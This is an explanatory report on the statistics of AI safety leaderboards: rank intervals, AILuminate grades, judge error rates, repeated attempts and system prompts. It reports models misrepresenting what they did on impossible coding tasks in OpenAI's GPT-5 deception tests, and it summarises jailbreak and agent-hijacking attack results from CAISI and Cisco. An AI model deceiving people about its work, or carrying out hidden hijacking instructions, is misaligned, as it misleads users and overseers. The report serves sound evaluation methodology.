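Tukey's range method corrects for this by basing the threshold on the gap that chance produces between the best and worst models. For 15 models, it raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.39 standard errors, or from 0.35 to 0.61 percentage points at rates near 2% on 12,000 prompts. A publisher who only compares each model with a single reference makes 14 comparisons instead of 105. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowance by 14, which gives a threshold of 2.91 standard errors. The publisher therefore needs to record the planned comparisons and the threshold before the test.

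Chance also makes the best-scoring model look safer than it is. Suppose 15 models all have a true violation rate of 2%, and each answers its own sample of 1,000 prompts. On average, the lowest measured rate will be about 1.3% and the highest about 2.8%. The first model appears to produce fewer than half the violations of the last, but a retest on fresh prompts would bring both back to about 2%. The effect is smaller when all the models answer the same prompts, because an unusually easy set lowers every model's violation rate. A publisher who wants to advertise the winner's score should take it from a second test.

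### Rank intervals

Ranks make these problems worse because they omit the size of the gaps between scores. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests. The report suggests that the tests may be too coarse to show meaningful differences, but a ranking would still give each model a different place.

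A *rank interval* is the range of positions a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores. In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter calculated such intervals for institutions such as schools and hospitals. They fitted one statistical model to all the institutions, drew many sets of true rates that fit the data, ranked the institutions in each set, and took the middle 95% of each institution's ranks. The statistical model also pulls extreme scores towards the average, especially those from small samples, which counteracts the winner's advantage.

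*Inference for Ranks* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2024) builds intervals for the score gaps between all pairs of models at once, using resampling to keep the chance of any false finding near 5%. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

Here is a simplified version with five made-up models, each tested on 2,000 separate prompts. For five models, Tukey's threshold is 2.73 standard errors.

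| Model | Violation rate | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1.0% | none | X, Y, Z | 1 to 2 |
| W | 1.6% | none | Y, Z | 1 to 3 |
| X | 2.4% | V | Z | 2 to 4 |
| Y | 3.0% | V, W | none | 3 to 5 |
| Z | 4.4% | V, W, X | none | 4 to 5 |

No two neighbouring models in this table are clearly different. V ties with W and W ties with X, but V is clearly safer than X, so sorting models into groups of "ties" can mislead.

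Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to school achievement across developed countries and found fairly robust conclusions about which countries did best and worst. Rankings of US areas by social mobility were also informative for the 50 most populous areas, but much less so when they covered every area or smaller neighbourhoods. A safety table of dozens of models with similar scores probably resembles these less informative rankings.

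### How leaderboards print ties

Some AI leaderboards show tied ranks. Scale AI's *Fortress* scores models on dangerous requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, and publishes a margin for each score. The page doesn't state how it ranks models, but in its table of 26, each model's rank equals one plus the number of models whose whole interval is better than that model's. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, share first place despite scores of 16.01 and 12.96, because their intervals overlap.

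Ranks on LMArena, a site where people vote on AI answers, have the same pattern. In October 2025, its web development leaderboard had three models in first place, four in fourth and two in fifth. At least seven models scored higher than each of the two in fifth, which makes sense if only four of them were clearly better.

This rule reports only the best rank in each model's rank interval. For models V to Z it would give 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the worst-scoring of five models would appear fourth. A model can also rank higher because it was tested less precisely. If Z had violated on 9 of only 200 prompts, its rate would be about the same, but its wider interval would overlap X's and it would rank third. As explained earlier, comparing whole intervals is stricter than the usual significance test, and this offers some protection against false findings when there are many models.

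A newer chart on Scale AI's page covers more than 50 models and doesn't follow the rule. It ranks the third-best score, 12.40 ± 1.48, third, but the rule would rank it second because only one other model's interval lies entirely below its interval. The chart ranks the entry with o3's score eighth, but the rule would rank it third. Since o3 appears both first and eighth on the same page, readers need to know how Scale AI calculated each rank.

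### How AILuminate assigns grades

MLCommons uses grades instead of ranks for AILuminate. MLCommons (2025) says in a press release that the grades come from 24,000 prompts, but that total includes the practice set. Anyone calculating an interval should use the 12,000 hidden prompts that, according to MLCommons, make up the official test in each language.

Four of the five grades depend on the ratio between a system's violation rate and that of a *reference model*, a model or blend of models against whose violation rate others are graded. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" models, which Ghosh and colleagues define as having relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two rates. It does this for the overall grade and again for each hazard. Only the top grade has an absolute limit. With a reference rate of 2%,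 the grades work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Violation rate | Violations in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | up to 0.1% | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | above 0.1%, up to 1% | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | above 1%, below 3% | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but under 3 times | 3% to just under 6% | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more | 720 or more |

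MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems: four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. These results all date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's models. The same page reports a Chinese trial with anonymous systems, in which 10 of 15 were Good. Maple and colleagues used a later version of the benchmark, 1.4, as the baseline for their jailbreak test in October 2026, although MLCommons' main benchmark page still described version 1.0 in June.

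Some systems are missing. The French edition of that page lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Such gaps affect a grade relative to a fixed reference less than they affect a rank, since a system's rank can improve when a safer competitor withdraws.

### What the judge's errors do to a grade

Ghosh and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds for each score from the judge's two error rates. They warn that the range between these bounds can span several grades and widens as a system's performance worsens. They designed the judge to avoid passing harmful answers, so it flags many safe ones. They argue that these false alarms matter much less for grades, because the reference model's score has the same bias.

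This argument works better for differences than for ratios. False flags push ratios towards 1, and so push grades towards the middle. Suppose the judge catches every violation but also flags 1% of safe answers. A reference model with a true rate of 1% will score about 2%, and a system with a true rate of 3% will score about 4%. The gap is still about two points, but the ratio falls from 3 to 2, which raises the system's grade from Poor to Fair. A system with a true rate of 0.4% should get a Very Good, but it will score about 1.4%, or 0.7 times the reference, and get a Good.

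The judge's errors also affect the Excellent grade, where no reference model offsets them. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a system that never violates will average 12 apparent violations on the official test and miss the top grade more than 40% of the time.

### Two systems on either side of a cut-off

Even with a perfect judge, systems with similar violation rates can get different grades because they fall on either side of a cut-off. If the reference rate is 2%, a system with 348 violations on 12,000 prompts (2.9%) has 1.45 times the reference rate and gets a Good, while a system with 372 violations on the same number of prompts (3.1%) has 1.55 times the reference rate and gets a Fair.

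The unpaired standard error of the gap is 0.22 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.6 points and the data don't distinguish the two systems. A paired test would distinguish them only if both had failed on more than about 285 of the same prompts. An unpaired test would need about 114,000 prompts per system to detect a true gap of this size with 80% power.

A system with 132 violations (1.1%) gets the same grade, Good, as the one with 348, although the gap between them is 1.8 points, or ten standard errors. The grades therefore hide a clear difference between these two systems, while separating two systems that the test can't distinguish.

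The reference rate is uncertain too. On 12,000 prompts, a score of 2% has an interval of about 1.8% to 2.3%, so the boundary between Good and Fair could be anywhere from 2.6% to 3.4%. Allowing for error in both the system's rate and the reference rate, the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 1.7 for the first system and 1.3 to 1.8 for the second. If their true rates were 2.9% and 3.1%, and MLCommons retested both systems and the reference on fresh prompts, each system would have roughly a one-in-three chance of getting the other's grade.

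Grades for single hazards are much less certain because each uses only 1,000 prompts. With 29 violations against 20 for the reference model, the ratio is again 1.45, but its interval is 0.8 to 2.5.

### A reference that moves

MLCommons picks its reference models from the best performers, so their measured rates will tend to be slightly too low because of luck. Using the worse of the two reference models reduces this bias. New models change the reference rate more than this bias does. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard, which prevents a grade from becoming easy to earn as the field gets safer. However, a system's grade can then fall even if its behaviour has not changed. If the reference rate drops from 2% to 1.2%, a system that stays at 2.5% falls from Good to Fair.

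The definition of an accessible model can also change. Maple and colleagues count models of up to 31 billion parameters as accessible in their jailbreak test, about double the limit in AILuminate 1.0. If the safety grades also use the higher limit, the larger pool could include safer models and so lower the reference rate.

Some published grades have changed. Mistral Large with output moderation was graded Good in the English table of 15 systems but Very Good in the results Stanford HAI published in 2026. The change could be due to a new reference, a revised judge or a different configuration, and readers who see only the two grades can't tell which.

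### Rules for advertising a grade

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to advertise only official results that MLCommons has published. Along with the grade, the company must give the system's name, the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, and the date it retrieved the result. It may not compare the grade with results from another version, another language or another organisation's benchmark. For example, it may not compare the Very Good grade that Google's Gemma 2 9b received in English with the Good grade it received in French. A company may combine several AILuminate results into its own composite if it explains the method, but it can't present the composite as official.

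Ghosh and colleagues describe further rules for developers. An advertised system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Developers must label results from retired versions as obsolete. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban.

These rules cover test conditions well but barely address noise. The required wording contains no violation rate, interval or reference rate, so a buyer who sees "Good" can't tell whether the system violates once in 1,000 prompts or once in 20, or how close it came to Fair. The grade names are also ambiguous. On a single page, MLCommons describes Good as both a "competitive" level of safety and the "minimum acceptable" one. On its French results page, MLCommons warns that a strong result only means the test found no critical weakness, which is a much weaker claim than "Very Good" suggests in an advertisement.

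The best argument for grades is that a manager deciding whether to buy a chatbot can use one without knowing what a standard error is. Grades also stop readers from treating scores in the same band, such as 1.8% and 1.9%, as different. Experiments are needed to test whether lay readers make better decisions with grades. The abrupt change in grade at each cut-off is easy to soften. A label such as "Good: 1.45 times the reference rate (1.2 to 1.7)" keeps the simple word and shows that the system might belong in the next band. MLCommons could also mark a grade as borderline whenever the interval crosses a cut-off, which would give the systems at 2.9% and 3.1% the same warning.

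## How much safety scores move when the test conditions change

The intervals and thresholds described so far account for chance variation within one fixed test. Sampling intervals don't reflect the publisher's choice of judge, number of tries or system prompt. Several research teams have measured the effect of these choices by keeping the model fixed and varying the test.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

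The cleanest way to test how a judge's instructions affect safety scores is to relabel the same answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) put 400 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench to six models and kept one answer to each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4-6, the only judge, then labelled the answers under 12 different sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the harmful act. They differed in phrasing, whether they required the judge to assess each claim separately, and whether they gave it an expert persona.

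DeepSeek V3's violation rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions given to the judge. The sampling margin on 400 prompts is only three to five percentage points either way. Most of the movement came from phrasing alone, since the rate varied by 20 points among three sets of instructions that had the same structure and gave the judge an expert persona. One of those sets called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another a "seasoned content safety specialist".

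Comparisons between models changed too. These are the violation rates of four of the models under three of the sets, all with a persona:

| Judge's instructions | GPT-4.1 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, wording 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Whole answer, wording 1 | 4.5% | 11.6% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| Whole answer, wording 3 | 5.2% | 17.7% | 22.1% | 21.9% |

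GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 tie in the top row, but Kimi's rate is more than three times GPT-4.1's in the bottom row. GLM-5 looks worse than Claude Sonnet 4-6 in the top row and better in the middle row. Large differences were more stable: DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12 sets.

Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test and caused most of the instability. Averaged over the six models, the violation rate moved by about 12 points between the mildest and strictest instructions. The rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, which could account for up to ten of those 12. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, so a benchmark without copyright requests would probably be much steadier. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions were most accurate.

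### Replacing the judge

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, changed the judge. They ran Garak, an open-source tool that automatically attacks a model and reports attack success rates, on three models in 25 attack categories. Most of Garak's own judges are simple rules, such as a search for refusal phrases. Erez and colleagues had an AI model, Grok-4.1, label the same set of about 23,000 answers. Its labels differed from those of Garak's judges on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

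A third judge, GPT-5.2, served as the reference. In the 22 unstable categories, Grok-4.1's verdicts matched the reference on 89% of answers and those from Garak's rules on 72%, although the rules matched it more often than Grok-4.1 did in four categories. Erez and colleagues drew an interval around each attack success rate, with a margin equal to the share of answers on which Grok-4.1 and the reference differed. If they differed on 20% of answers and the rate based on Grok-4.1's verdicts was 40%, the interval would run from 20% to 60%. The widest margin was 33 percentage points.

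This interval shows the largest shift that could result from replacing one judge with the other, which happens only if every disagreement goes the same way. If half go each way, the two judges report the same rate. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out sampling error and more prompts won't narrow it. It also treats GPT-5.2 as correct, although GPT-5.2 disagreed with a human reviewer on 7% of a sample of 200 answers. Publishers can still use the interval if they label it "range across judges" and draw it separately from the sampling interval.

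Human labels give a better reference, but they are expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four widely used judges against 6,642 human labels, on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did barely better than chance. However, the human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. The result therefore applies to difficult cases and is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on a whole benchmark, where most answers may be plain refusals. Adding more judges did not reliably help, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong label.

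### How a fairly accurate judge distorts low scores

False alarms distort comparisons of low scores, and therefore AILuminate's grades, even when the judge seems accurate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of safe answers. On 1,000 prompts, a model with a true violation rate of 2% gives 20 violating answers and 980 safe ones. The judge flags 18 of the violations and about 29 of the safe answers, so the reported rate is about 4.7%. For a model with twice that true rate, 4%, the judge flags 36 violations and about 29 safe answers, so the reported rate is about 6.5%.

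The reported gap is 1.7 points, slightly less than the true gap of 2, but the reported ratio is 1.4 instead of 2. More than half of the first model's reported violations are false alarms.

The general relationship, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives in equivalent form, is:

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI judges:

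true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first model this is (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 2%.

The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, which testers have to estimate from human labels. If reviewers label 500 safe answers and the judge wrongly flagged 15 of them, the false-alarm rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 4.9%. A reported rate of 4.74% then corrects to 3.3% using the low end of that interval and to slightly below zero using the high end. Reviewers would have to label about 4,500 safe answers to estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point.

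The labelled answers also have to resemble the ones in the test. In the MLCommons jailbreak test, they didn't. The formula, using the judge's error rates on the labelled answers, converts the measured violation rate of 11.08% for plain prompts into a true rate of −59%, which is impossible.

When violations are rare, it may take less work to have people check every answer the judge flags. In the example above, they would read about 47 answers for one model and 65 for the other. This removes the false alarms and leaves rates of 1.8% and 3.6%, which restores the twofold ratio. Both rates are still slightly too low because the judge missed some violations, and the ratio is right only if it missed the same share for both models.

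### Judges that treat two models differently

A judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it is grading. Suppose two models both have a true unsafe-answer rate of 2%, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe answers from one and 5% from the other, perhaps because the second adds long explanations to its refusals. The reported rates are then 4.7% and 6.7%. That gap is about the same as the one between models with true rates of 2% and 4%.

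A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still report different attack success rates when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each system succeed and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite a real case from a published jailbreak study, in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made that mistake with other models.

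The correction formula can make this problem worse if testers estimate the error rates once and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, showed it as 12.7 points worse. After correction with shared error rates, it appeared 33 points worse, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points worse, which excluded the true difference.

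The cause was the formula's denominator, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. With separate error rates for each model, the result was no longer confidently wrong, but its interval was more than 100 points wide.

Prediction-powered inference did better. It starts with the rate among the human-labelled answers and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on the labelled part. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, and zero when the judge is useless. In biology, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, and the interval still didn't include the true gap.

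Fiedler measured accuracy on exam-style questions, and a safety judge may be more or less accurate, but the practical advice still applies. Publishers should estimate the judge's two error rates separately for each model, report them with intervals, and make a weaker claim if the rates differ between models.

### The number of attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A table could truthfully report either figure as the attack success rate.

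The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, measured how repeated tries change the success rate of attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads during legitimate work. Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. The agents ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

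On average, a fifth of the scenarios never succeeded in 25 tries. Practically all of them would have if every try had an independent 57% chance of success, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. This means a single-try average can't be converted into a rate for many tries. If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing on each try at any request, it will fail at least once on about 40% of requests after ten tries each. If it always fails on the same 5% of requests and never on the rest, the rate stays at 5%.

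Temperature affects the success rate of harmful requests differently depending on whether each request gets one try or many. Chouldechova and colleagues gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests under 49 combinations of settings and collected 49 answers to each request under each combination. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because many requests that almost never succeeded at lower temperatures succeeded occasionally at higher ones.

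Extra tries also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. With a 3% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a model that never violates would appear to fail on 26% of requests after ten tries. For example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that an attack that collects up to 10,000 answers per request looked like the most effective of those compared, but came last once the results were adjusted for the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

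### Wording, system prompts and settings

Small changes to a prompt can move scores even when the meaning stays the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases to standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average performance fell by as much as 21%, and a single type of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. Typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. They ran each version once, so some of this is ordinary variation between runs. The tests also measured ability, not safety, and a change that makes a model less accurate may not make it more willing to help with a crime.

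For safety tests, the best evidence concerns system prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing anything that might enable harm. They asked whether a stricter prompt makes a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or just readier to refuse. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve:

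discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to refuse = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Average reluctance to refuse was 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. Their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones (discrimination) changed much less. At the study's average discrimination of about 2.37, this drop in reluctance corresponds to refusing 81% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe requests instead of 4%. A table that showed only the unsafe requests would make the stricter prompt look like a seven-point safety improvement and leave out the extra refusals of safe requests.

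The sizes of these changes are uncertain, partly because the judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose final labels matched a human reviewer's on only 69% of 105 answers. The samples also differed in size. The ten open models answered 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 each. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a change in the same direction, using requests whose harmful purpose emerges only when a model combines separate pieces of information. A safety-focused system prompt made all three tested models safer, with mixed effects on harmless requests.

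Sampling settings change the verdicts on many individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the sampling) at each. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, which should make answers repeatable, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

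These changes partly cancel out in the total, so they matter more for claims about single prompts and for small tests. Copyright requests were again the least stable, with 89% failing Larsen's standard for consistency. Together with Zhang's result, this is a good reason to report copyright separately from other hazards.

Publishers should also treat reasoning effort as a test condition. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to limit cost, and they caution that its scores are a lower bound on what it can do. Larsen did not vary reasoning effort, and neither did Gupta and Tanwisuth, so their results don't show how much it changes a violation rate.

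The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with eight billion parameters that was fine-tuned on school maths problems. After fine-tuning, its harmfulness rate was well below the original model's on one safety benchmark and above it on another.

### What makes two attack success rates comparable

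Chouldechova and colleagues say two scores can be compared only if they measure comparable quantities and measure them validly. An attack success rate measures a probability that depends on three choices: which harmful goals the attacker might have, what counts as success, and what resources the attacker has, including the number of tries.

A published study introduced a new attack that had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established attack, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. Chance can't explain this gap, because even with only 100 prompts, the 95% intervals would be about 81% to 94% and 23% to 41%.

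The new attack, however, collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 combinations of settings. An automated scorer picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the attack counted as successful if the judge flagged that answer. The established attack refined its prompt over 500 steps and was then judged on a single answer. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a 0.6% chance per try would produce an 89% success rate over 392 tries. The two figures are therefore consistent with the new attack being far weaker per answer than the established one.

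The accuracy of the measurements is also doubtful. The scorer and the judge were models trained in the same way on similar data, so an answer that misled one was fairly likely to mislead the other. The researchers did notice that their judge flagged some answers with no real content, and they removed those answers.

This doesn't prove that the new attack was worse. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would also give the established attack 392 tries, using prompts from different stages of its refinement. The 89% figure is still a valid measure of how often someone who can easily collect hundreds of answers will get a harmful one, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to release the model. But it can't be reported in the same column as a single-try rate.

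In another check, they sent the 160 plain requests from the jailbreak study with the request about dating apps to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the study's 17 sophisticated attacks had scored 88%, with a different judge and about 50 tries. Much of the apparent power of such attacks may therefore come from repetition.

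Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed that study's ten requests about political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate in this category is therefore weak evidence of danger.

### Whether every model should face the same attacks

A good objection to identical test conditions is that attackers adapt to their target, so a fixed list of attacks overstates the safety of any model it was not designed for.

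Testing a model only against existing attacks can badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do. In CAISI's tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for the upgraded model, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace. When they tried these attacks on tasks they had held back, the best one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated environments.

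If testers tailor attacks to only one model, that model will look worse because they tried harder. The framework of Chouldechova and colleagues can avoid this problem because it requires comparable probabilities, not identical prompts. For example, "the best that a skilled team can do in 40 hours, with 25 tries per request" describes the same kind of attacker for every model, even if the attacks differ.

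Even with equal budgets, one team may have a lucky idea about one model, and an interval based on the number of prompts doesn't account for this. Assigning two or more teams to each model would give some indication of how much the result depends on the team, though few publishers could afford it. The fixed list is cheaper and easier to repeat, and it shows whether a model is still vulnerable to known attacks. The best table has both results in separate columns. If a table has only the fixed-list results, its heading should make clear that the score measures resistance to known attacks.

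### What a table must hold equal or disclose

The table below covers the main conditions. If a publisher can't keep a condition the same, it should report the difference next to the affected score, not in an appendix.

| Condition | Keep the same for every model | Disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full set, including its wording | Source, selection method and number for each hazard |
| Judge | Model, version and instructions | The full instructions, and the catch and false-alarm rates for each model |
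| Attempts | Number of tries and the rule for success | Whether one success in several tries counts |
| System prompt | The text, or the rule for choosing it | The text, and the refusal rate on harmless requests |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and answer length | Their values, and the number of runs |
| Safeguards | All on or all off | Which were active, and whether testers used the developer's service or a downloaded model |
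| Attacks | The list, or the budget for tailored attacks | Which models the attacks were developed on, and the time spent |
| Model | Period of testing | Exact version and date |

Some settings can't be set to the same value on every model. For example, developers may offer different reasoning levels, and "high" on one model may not match "high" on another. The publisher can then apply one rule to every model, such as using the product's default, and report the actual value for each.

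Whether safety tests should use the same system prompt for every model depends on who will use the results. A company that will write its own system prompt needs to see the models compared under a common one. Someone choosing between finished chatbots needs each product tested as sold, with its own system prompt and filters. A table of those results compares products, so its title should not attribute the differences to the underlying models.

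Publishers should also test how much their choice of judge affects the scores. Relabelling stored answers under three or four reasonable sets of instructions takes little work compared with running the models again. If two models swap ranks, the table should show their order as unresolved, however narrow their sampling intervals are. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave the definition of success ambiguous, and that a faulty comparison usually can't be repaired afterwards without detailed records. A publisher who keeps every answer, with its prompt, settings and label, lets others apply a better judge later.

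## Comparisons published by AI developers and security firms

Developers publish safety comparisons in launch presentations, blog posts and *system cards*, the technical reports that accompany new models. Security firms publish theirs as research posts, which journalists summarise. These publications often leave out the number of prompts or an uncertainty interval, but readers can sometimes work out from the published figures which differences are too large to be due to chance.

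### OpenAI's mislabelled deception chart

In the livestream introducing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart comparing it with an earlier model, o3, on "coding deception". The test gives a model coding tasks that it can't complete, for example because it has no network access, and measures the share of answers that misrepresent what the model did. The chart labelled GPT-5's rate 50.0% and o3's 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was shorter, as FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out.

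The labels on a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch video showed GPT-5 as slightly more deceptive than o3, while the bars correctly showed it as much less deceptive. OpenAI then posted a revised chart with a rate of 16.5% for GPT-5, which matches the height of the original bar, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives the rates as 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3.

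The system card doesn't state how many tasks the test had. By the sample-size formula for separate sets of prompts, a test needs about 34 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 47% and 17%, and about 5,800 for a difference between 47.4% and 50.0%. The real gap is therefore probably not noise, but the mislabelled one could easily have been, and viewers who knew the number of tasks would have had a reason to doubt it. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle. If the two models were equally deceptive and the obstacles were independent, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

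OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gives the number of tasks for a test of coding ability (477) but not for its deception results. One of those results is that o3 confidently described missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The system card's table of deception results is also easy to misread, because lower scores are better on the first three tests but higher scores are better on the fourth. The fourth test measures how well a model recognises questions that it can't answer. GPT-5 scored 0.53 on it and o3 scored 0.44, so a reader who assumed that lower was better would wrongly conclude that o3 had done better. Converting the fourth score to a failure rate would fix this.

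OpenAI also reports that an automated monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive in conversations representative of real use. In the system card, OpenAI estimates that 81% of the monitor's flags are correct and that it catches 84% of deceptive responses. If the 81% applies to o3's conversations, about 0.9 points of o3's 4.8% are false alarms. If GPT-5 has the same false-alarm rate and the monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses from both models, the true rates would be about 4.6% and 1.4%. That is a more than threefold drop, compared with a little over twofold in the reported figures. Readers can make this estimate only because OpenAI published the monitor's error rates, and it is rough because OpenAI measured them on a separate internal dataset.

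### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese start-up. Cisco drew 50 of HarmBench's 400 prompts at random and used an automatic jailbreaking algorithm to try them on DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o1-preview and several other models. The attack success rate was 100% for DeepSeek R1, 26% for o1-preview and, according to SecurityWeek, between 36% and 96% for the other models.

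With 50 prompts, each percentage converts to a whole number of successful attacks, which is enough to calculate Wilson intervals:

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Highest of the others | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Lowest of the others | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

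The gap between DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences at each end of the table could be.

A paired test normally requires prompt-by-prompt results, but a comparison with DeepSeek R1 does not, because DeepSeek R1 failed on every prompt and another model could differ from it only by doing better. If all the models faced the same 50 prompts, the model with an attack success rate of 96% did better on two of them, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.5. A model would have to resist at least six attacks, for a rate of 88% or less, to differ significantly from DeepSeek R1.

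o1-preview did best, resisting attacks on five more prompts than the next-best model. Even if it resisted every attack that model resisted and five more, the p-value would be 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. It is clearly better than models with attack success rates of about 46% or more. For a model between 38% and 44%, whether o1-preview is clearly better depends on how many failures the two models share.

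These results support the claim that DeepSeek R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1-preview, but they don't establish that DeepSeek R1 was the worst model tested or that o1-preview was the best.

Fortune (2025) made a stronger claim, writing that DeepSeek R1 had "failed every single test". It also quoted the researchers' statement that this "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which had shown at least partial resistance. The model with a 96% attack success rate counted as partially resistant because it blocked two of the 50 attacks.

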